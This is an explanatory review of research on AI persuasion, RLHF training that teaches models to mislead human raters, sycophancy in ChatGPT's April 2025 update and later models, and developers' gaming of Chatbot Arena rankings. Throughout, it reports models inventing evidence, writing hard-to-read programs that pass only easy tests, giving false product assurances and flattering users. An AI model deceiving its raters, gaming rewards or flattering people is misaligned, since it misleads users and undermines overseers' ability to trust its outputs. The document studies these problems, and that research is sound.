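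Arguing for the right answer helped an AI persuader mainly when the listener already knew something. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimate that it raised the chance of success by about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but by only about 1 point when they were 50% confident. A reward model trained on such outcomes would learn little about truth from the questions on which people most need help. These participants also heard only one side, unlike judges in experiments where two AIs argue opposite sides and can expose each other's errors.

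### Which tactics worked

Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. The odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high when an AI adviser flattered a participant who disagreed with it, and similarly higher when it made misleading statements. Persuasion was less likely when the adviser appealed to authority or acknowledged the participant's point of view. When the adviser's first message contained flattery, the odds were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of the participant's opening stance. The researchers did not randomly assign the tactics, so the tactics may partly reflect how a conversation was already going. Human coders also often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

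The evidence on whether confident language makes chatbots more persuasive is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "absolutely" more than human persuaders did, and that these words partly accounted for its advantage. In the comparison with expert persuaders, newer chatbots used fewer such words than people and were still more persuasive. Confident wording may help, but it is not essential, so a counter-metric that penalized it would miss much of what makes chatbots persuasive.

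### A newer model with accurate claims

The closest test by another team suggests that replies can contain many claims and still be accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) told GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, to use facts and evidence, and had it discuss 60 of the original issues with 1,500 British adults. It made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the average for the chatbots in the 2025 experiments. Under the same fact-checking method, 95.7% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 62% for GPT-4o given that instruction. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no warning or label.

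This fits the idea that earlier models ran out of reliable facts, since a model with more knowledge can make more claims before its accuracy drops. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the claims more than a year later, when the web held different information, and chose issues on which the earlier chatbots had been persuasive. They also did not select the best of several replies, so their result can't show whether selection would still reduce accuracy. Researchers could test this directly by running the 2025 reward model on a newer model's drafts and fact-checking both the chosen and the rejected replies.

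Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested two warnings. A label saying the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone had already realized they were talking to a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points. This warning protects people from hidden persuasion but not specifically from falsehood. Almost all the claims in this experiment were accurate, so the warning mostly made people less receptive to true information.

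## The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead raters

The teams behind the political chatbots wanted to change people's minds, whereas developers who use RLHF usually want answers that raters judge to be good. But a model trained for that might also get better at convincing raters that its wrong answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened in both tasks they tested. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the often-cited paper in 2025. In 2026 the conference's blog track published a re-examination that found serious faults in the training.

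### Long stories, short programs and a time limit

In one task, a language model answered a question about a roughly 5,000-token story by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the stories with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other from general votes on chatbot answers. For the programs, they first watched raters work and saw that each rater wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

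Thirty-five freelancers judged answers about the stories, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The freelancers had three minutes per question, with the whole story on screen. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. At 240 words a minute, reading an average story would take about 16 minutes, so most of the freelancers could only skim or search it.

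| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted (false positives) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed could not affect the comparison. The raters had not become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

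After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, which is worse than chance. Approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6. If accuracy stayed at 50%, these figures imply that training made raters more likely to accept wrong answers and about 10 points less likely to accept right ones, a drop the paper does not discuss.

### How the trained models fooled raters

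Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence about the stories, but the trained model's was more believable. In one answer it produced detailed statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, which a rater cited as proof. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The trained model kept to one conclusion, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, a contradiction that raters could notice.

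The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own simple tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model only for correct answers or programs that passed all the tests. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main runs. Reinforcement learning alone therefore can't account for most of the effect.

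The problem was hard to detect from a model's internal activity. A probe identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. Using the original code for the stories and the general reward model, the researchers again found that reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

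A possible explanation lies in the code, which cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, with none of the story, so it had no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

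Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention the shortening. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it omits the story from the language model's inputs too, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

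To separate these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so reward hacking, as they define it, had disappeared while the stories were still missing. This undercuts their statement that the missing stories were entirely responsible for the hacking. The newer model or the reasoning must have helped remove it.

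Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues argued that approval rose without a matching rise in accuracy, which could happen even if accuracy stayed flat. Only a test on people could show whether the wrong answers had become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also tested only one of the three settings, because each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days.

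According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes. They added that judges in an earlier debate experiment had not seen the full story. Those judges did, however, see quotations and opposing arguments. The reply is partly right about hurried raters, but even a hurried rater can search a story for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. It is a weaker defence of shortening the language model's copy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally supply the document.

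### What survives of the original result

The re-examination does not contradict the measurements on people, which showed that raters with the story in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained. It undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced this effect, at least for the stories. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless cited the original study in 2026 as evidence of what RLHF does to models.

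The programming result is better supported. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But if the control run had the same limits, they can't explain why false positives rose so much more when the reward depended on two easy tests. The simpler explanation is that the model learned to pass easy tests, which were the kind the raters wrote. Training on a thorough set of tests would remove much of the incentive to write programs that pass only easy ones.

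Nobody has checked how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. If raters accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, as they did after the original training with the general reward model, they would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases, because 28% of its answers are wrong. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and raters accepted 46.7% of those, or about 24% of all cases. Training would then have reduced the number of accepted errors while making each remaining error harder to catch.

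### When the model knows the truth and the judge cannot check

The dispute suggests that training favours persuasion when neither the model nor its judge (the rater or reward model that scores it) can work out the truth, and correctness when both can. Two related papers show what can happen when only the model can do so.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, while the customer saw at most the price and had to ask about the rest. A larger Llama model played the customer. In one version, the larger model rated the assistant straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learned whether the chosen product met the customer's needs.

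The team then tested both assistants with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on later ratings. Once buyers learned what they had bought, satisfaction was 2.65 for the first assistant and 3.71 for the second. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision from −1 for an unsuitable product, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. The first assistant averaged −0.16, worse than buying nothing, and the second averaged 0.43.

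The same team examined the assistants' claims in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). When the product information showed that a feature was missing, the model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training on immediate ratings and 67.9% afterwards. When the information did not mention the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims, so confusion alone does not explain the change.

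These experiments used simulated raters, small models and one narrow task, but they still show that giving a model the facts is not enough if its judge can't check them. The reverse case, where the judge has the facts but the model doesn't, is harder to find. Wen and colleagues' control run comes closest, since the reward was always correct and the model presumably saw the same shortened stories.

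| Who can reach the truth | Experiment | Result | Similar real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wen and colleagues, stories | Accuracy flat, wrong answers more convincing | Questions about a file that failed to load, rated by someone who has not read it; long-range forecasts |
| Model only | Liang and colleagues, shopping | Many more false assurances | Specialist advice rated by lay people; an AI agent's report on hours of its own work |
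| Judge only | Wen and colleagues, control run | Accuracy up, false positives up much less | Obscure facts scored against an answer key |
| Both | Chandna and colleagues, full stories | Accuracy up from 49% to 72% | Summaries of a short text; programs with thorough tests |

A single chatbot faces all four situations, often within one conversation. Better models and search tools move many tasks out of the "neither" row, and into "model only" if raters get no comparable help.

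### How well paid raters can check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 475 paid raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The raters, who were free to search the web, worked through about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time.

Taking the most common verdict on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters must have shared many of their errors. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%, but did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (60.5% against 71.3%).

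Jain and colleagues then gave raters help on those difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to trust it too much, while showing only search results and quoted evidence helped without causing overtrust. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the verdicts of raters who had this evidence gave 91.3% accuracy. But the evidence stopped helping raters as they improved with practice.

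Raters who can't check an answer tend to judge it by how it looks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Checking also takes effort, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people reviewing AI suggestions had a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. More time probably helps. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at judging whether material was relevant and trustworthy, though the differences were modest and the participants were not rating AI answers.

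Raters may also have little attachment to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 paid raters to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On one trial in five, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Raters failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had just rejected. This suggests that asking raters to justify a choice is a poor check on it, though the original choices may have been sound.

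Wu also reversed some of the labels in a public set of human ratings and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners did limited damage, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad. Hurried raters are most likely to err on close pairs, so an average error rate may understate the harm. Reversing half of all labels at random left no information in them, and best-of-64 selection then produced no real improvement. The reward model's scores still rose with n, and it increasingly favoured longer answers.

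What counts as an error is less clear for questions of value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from human-feedback data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Confident errors without misled raters

If preference training teaches models to persuade, they might make confident mistakes more often afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted such mistakes at each stage of training for one openly documented model based on Llama 3.1. The study asked the model 22,267 factual questions and classed an answer as confident if the model gave the answer's words an average probability of at least 95%.

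| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 63 | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 621 | 12% |
| After training on automatically checked answers | 852 | 13% |

Preference training more than doubled the number of confident errors, but the preferences did not come from paid raters. The number rose again in the last stage, when a program checked the answers, so there was no rater to persuade. Confident correct answers also became much more common at every stage, which is why the last column rises more slowly than the count. The paper's results should be read with some caution because its tables are inconsistent on whether further training made models more or less accurate overall. The paper also measures confidence by the model's internal probabilities, which may differ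 from how confident an answer sounds to a reader.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison by training copies of a small Qwen model on the same data in three ways: imitation of correct answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. On tasks with set options, the preference data paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, so it never favoured a falsehood. Preference training and reinforcement learning still made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, while imitation left the model well calibrated.

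Overconfidence can come from the training method even when every label is right, so a rise in confident errors does not prove that a model has learned to fool its raters. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on the preferences of paid raters who have access to the sources and another on the preferences of paid raters who don't, then ask new raters to judge both copies' wrong answers under a time limit. No such experiment appears to be public as of December 2026.

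## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

The studies of misled raters used small models and paid participants. In April 2025 OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It trained a new version partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then on 2 May in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

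### A new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

ChatGPT then ran on the GPT-4o model. OpenAI trained each update with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals. Some measured whether answers were correct, helpful or safe, and others measured whether users liked them. The weight of each signal helped determine how the model behaved.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably increased the sycophancy by favouring agreeable answers.

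OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 1 point under the old reward, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.6 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, so training favours flattery. Testing each change separately would have given little warning, and OpenAI says that each had looked beneficial on its own.

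The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

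### Why the checks failed

| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No warning mentioned | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some found the behaviour slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
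| A/B test on a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | It measured approval and use |

OpenAI had more checks than a headline test, which often relies on clicks alone, but its A/B test partly reused the training signal. The test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test. Like YouTube's surveys, the test could reveal prediction error but not rater error, because people who enjoy undeserved praise will also enjoy it during a test.

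Counting return visits also favoured flattery, although a similar measure had helped Bing spot bad search results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that a version labelled "HH" became the favourite in A/B tests because users came back more often.

Flattery is also hard to recognize in a single answer. Someone who is told their business plan is brilliant can't tell whether ChatGPT would have praised any plan. Users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) detected flattery by comparing its answers with those of other chatbots or earlier releases, or by pretending to be a second person. Those who noticed it reported distrust and frustration. Users who give a thumbs-up are rating one answer, before they have made any such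 comparison. This may help explain why people in the A/B test liked the update but the wider public complained about it within days.

### What OpenAI's account leaves unproved

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It gave no sycophancy scores for the old and new versions, and no results from training the model with one change removed at a time. Testing every combination of three changes would require training eight versions of the model. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether the thumbs-up reward alone would have caused the problem, or whether the problem would have occurred without it. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

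Some of the trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored in April also had problems with sycophancy.

Research on open models gives another reason not to blame user ratings alone. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers but before preference training, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage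 points.

In one model, OLMo 3, a later stage had a much larger effect. The share of opinion questions on which it sided with the user rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% after training on automatically checked answers, without human raters. These results make it more plausible that OpenAI's fresher data contributed. But they don't rule out the thumbs-up reward as a cause, because these models' preference data did not consist of ChatGPT users' ratings of their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings produce more sycophancy.

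Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, as saying that managers overruled the team after the A/B results. Better tests might have prevented the launch if OpenAI's account is right, but by the newspaper's account the company already had a fairly specific warning and chose to rely on the A/B results.

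### OpenAI's counter-measures

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only expert impressions or indirect measurements and an A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. The promise about expert impressions addresses the April decision most directly, because the experts' doubts were the only warning OpenAI describes.

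In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This resembles the satisfaction surveys that YouTube adopted to correct for clicks, and it may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI, while others used a neutral or challenging one, or none. Those who used the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed.

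A developer using those ratings would have favoured the sycophantic version even after three weeks. But ratings of the chatbot would not show that users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### Sycophancy results since the update

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported measurements of sycophancy, which the April launch had lacked. The *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes significant advances in reducing sycophancy, and the blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The post welcomes the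 improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

OpenAI's later reports focus on related problems. *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations* says that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. *GPT-5.1* reports that the next version of the default model did slightly worse than the October one in tests of mental health and emotional reliance, and adds measurements from A/B testing.

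OpenAI's 2026 system cards continue to cover emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no statistically significant decline on this measure. OpenAI also saw no increase in bad responses during online experiments, but said it would investigate why its offline and online results differed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improves on its predecessor in emotional reliance. Neither card's sections on conversational safety and factual errors give a sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's 0.052. Emotional reliance is a poor substitute, because a chatbot can discourage dependence and still praise a bad business plan.

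Both cards describe a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users have flagged factual errors, then tests new models on them. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a grading model with web access checked the answers. OpenAI therefore uses complaints to choose test questions without relying on users to judge whether the new answers are true. The method still misses false answers that nobody noticed, though OpenAI also tests other sets of prompts.

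Other developers and researchers report lower sycophancy in some newer models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on the company's own sycophancy tests, according to the online assessment *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared how often 17 models reversed their stance. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the small open model Mistral-7B, and more capable models tended to have lower rates.

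### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

If people prefer flattery, a company that trains on their ratings will keep having to correct for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, found that they do. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. (The figure appears to be in percentage points, since it includes a set of Reddit posts on which the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was zero.)

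They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either supportive or critical. Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. They often called the supportive AI "objective" or "fair".

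After the live chats, users of the supportive AI felt about 25% more in the right than users of the critical AI and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received supportive replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In their experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's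 leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later conversation, a difference of borderline significance. These effects are tiny, but they give developers no reason to add flattery.

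Advice from the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people leaning in opposite directions closer together. Without AI, those choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate.

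### Why the studies differ

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | Personal situations | Mostly economic decisions |
| Alternative to the sycophantic AI | One that criticized the user | One neutral AI and one challenging AI | One that was already fairly sycophantic |
| Measure of preference | Ratings and stated willingness to return | Which AI people would continue with | Ratings and a choice that could affect a later chat |
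| Result | People preferred the sycophantic AI | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI | People slightly disliked extra sycophancy |

The two studies' results probably differ in large part because they compared sycophancy with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism, so some participants may have disliked being criticised more than they liked being flattered. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people often took "neutral" replies as support. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic replies with more sycophantic ones. People may prefer a moderately supportive chatbot to both a critical one and a gushing one, which would fit both results. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

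But dislike of criticism can't be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If the same preferences held in paired comparisons, it would beat either alternative roughly 70% of the time, a lead of almost 0.9 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging AI more often cited objective advice. This may also be a problem for OpenAI's plan to let users choose ChatGPT's personality, since many may choose the flattering one.

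What people want from a response also depends on the topic. Someone deciding how to divide a budget mainly wants a good answer, and may earn money for finding it, while someone describing a quarrel may want reassurance. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity is at stake. OpenAI's ratings presumably covered both kinds of conversation, and the company said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

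The studies disagree less about sycophancy's influence than their conclusions suggest, because in both, more agreement from the chatbot left people closer to where they had started. Cheng and colleagues had no group that made its judgments without AI, so they can't say whether a supportive chatbot is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, and found that the more sycophantic chatbot brought opposing choices only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which was not statistically significant. Adding sycophancy therefore removed most of the benefit of the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect some bias and discount it. That discounting would fail if a chatbot suddenly became more flattering than they were used to, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

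Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the large reductions that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. However, the messages described ordinary decisions, while OpenAI's offline test used prompts that could elicit a bad response. Companies may therefore have reduced the worst flattery without changing how models present everyday choices. The survey would also have missed a ChatGPT update that lasted only a few days.

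## Choosing model versions by public vote on Chatbot Arena

OpenAI tested its flattering update on its own users. Developers can also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of AI answers. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users. Companies advertise their Arena rankings, so they have good reason to enter whichever version voters will like best.

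### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models also use. Here each score belongs to a model rather than to a single answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the conversion to the site's scale:

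Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β,

where β is the model's Bradley–Terry score. Ignoring ties, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes, a lead of 100 points about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Chance gives a score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models a standard deviation of about 6 points.

Voters can choose an answer without checking whether it is true.

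### Testing many private versions

Late in development, a company often has several versions of a model that perform about equally well overall but have different strengths. Chatbot Arena lets developers enter these versions under code names and see how voters score them. A developer who enters 20 versions and publishes only the top one is applying best-of-n to whole models, so the choice affects every answer the published model will give.

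Singh and colleagues collected votes between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the site. They traced 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta's total rises to 43 when the site's separate image leaderboard is included. These numbers are approximate, because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong. LMArena itself reported more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

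The researchers then simulated a developer whose versions averaged 1,200 points. The expected top score rose with the number of versions, and 20 versions added about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper says that 10 versions add about 100 points, but the main text and appendix don't support this.) A developer whose models were weaker on average could therefore outrank a rival who entered only one.

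Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how widely the versions' scores varied in their simulation, and that the result depended on this choice. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

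### Separating luck from appeal to voters

A version can come top because it had a lucky run of votes or because voters really do prefer it. Only the lucky part is the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues estimate the top version's lead over the average as

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N),

where N is the number of versions, σ_true is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σ_noise is the standard deviation caused by chance. The second factor is an upper bound, so the table uses the exact expected maximum for 27 versions with 3,000 votes each.

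| | All versions equally good | True scores vary by 20 points (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Top version's expected lead | 13 points | 42 points |
| Part due to luck | 13 points | 4 points |
| Part that new voters would confirm | 0 points | 38 points |

Arena's figure of 11 points seems to cover luck alone, which would explain most of the gap between it and the simulation's 50 points. With 50 equally good versions, where any lead is luck, the exact calculation gives a lead of about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. Most of the simulation's 50 points come from real differences between versions, which new votes would not remove.

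Arena considers that part a benefit, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if voters prefer better answers. But if they also prefer longer or friendlier ones, some of the 38 points will reflect length or friendliness, and collecting more votes from similar people will not remove them.

The 20-point spread is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence about it. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so this gap is due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the published margins are 95% intervals, that gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in appeal.

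Private tests also give developers more of the site's prompts to train on. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version in the contest to 19.4% with three. To see how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures. They compared the copies with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

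Arena objects that an AI judge, not people, decided these comparisons. The result still shows that a model can do much better with an AI judge on Arena-style prompts without gaining knowledge. But because people vote on the site itself, it can't show how many points a developer would gain there.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the public could not use this version, and that Meta disclosed in fine print that it had optimized it "for conversationality".

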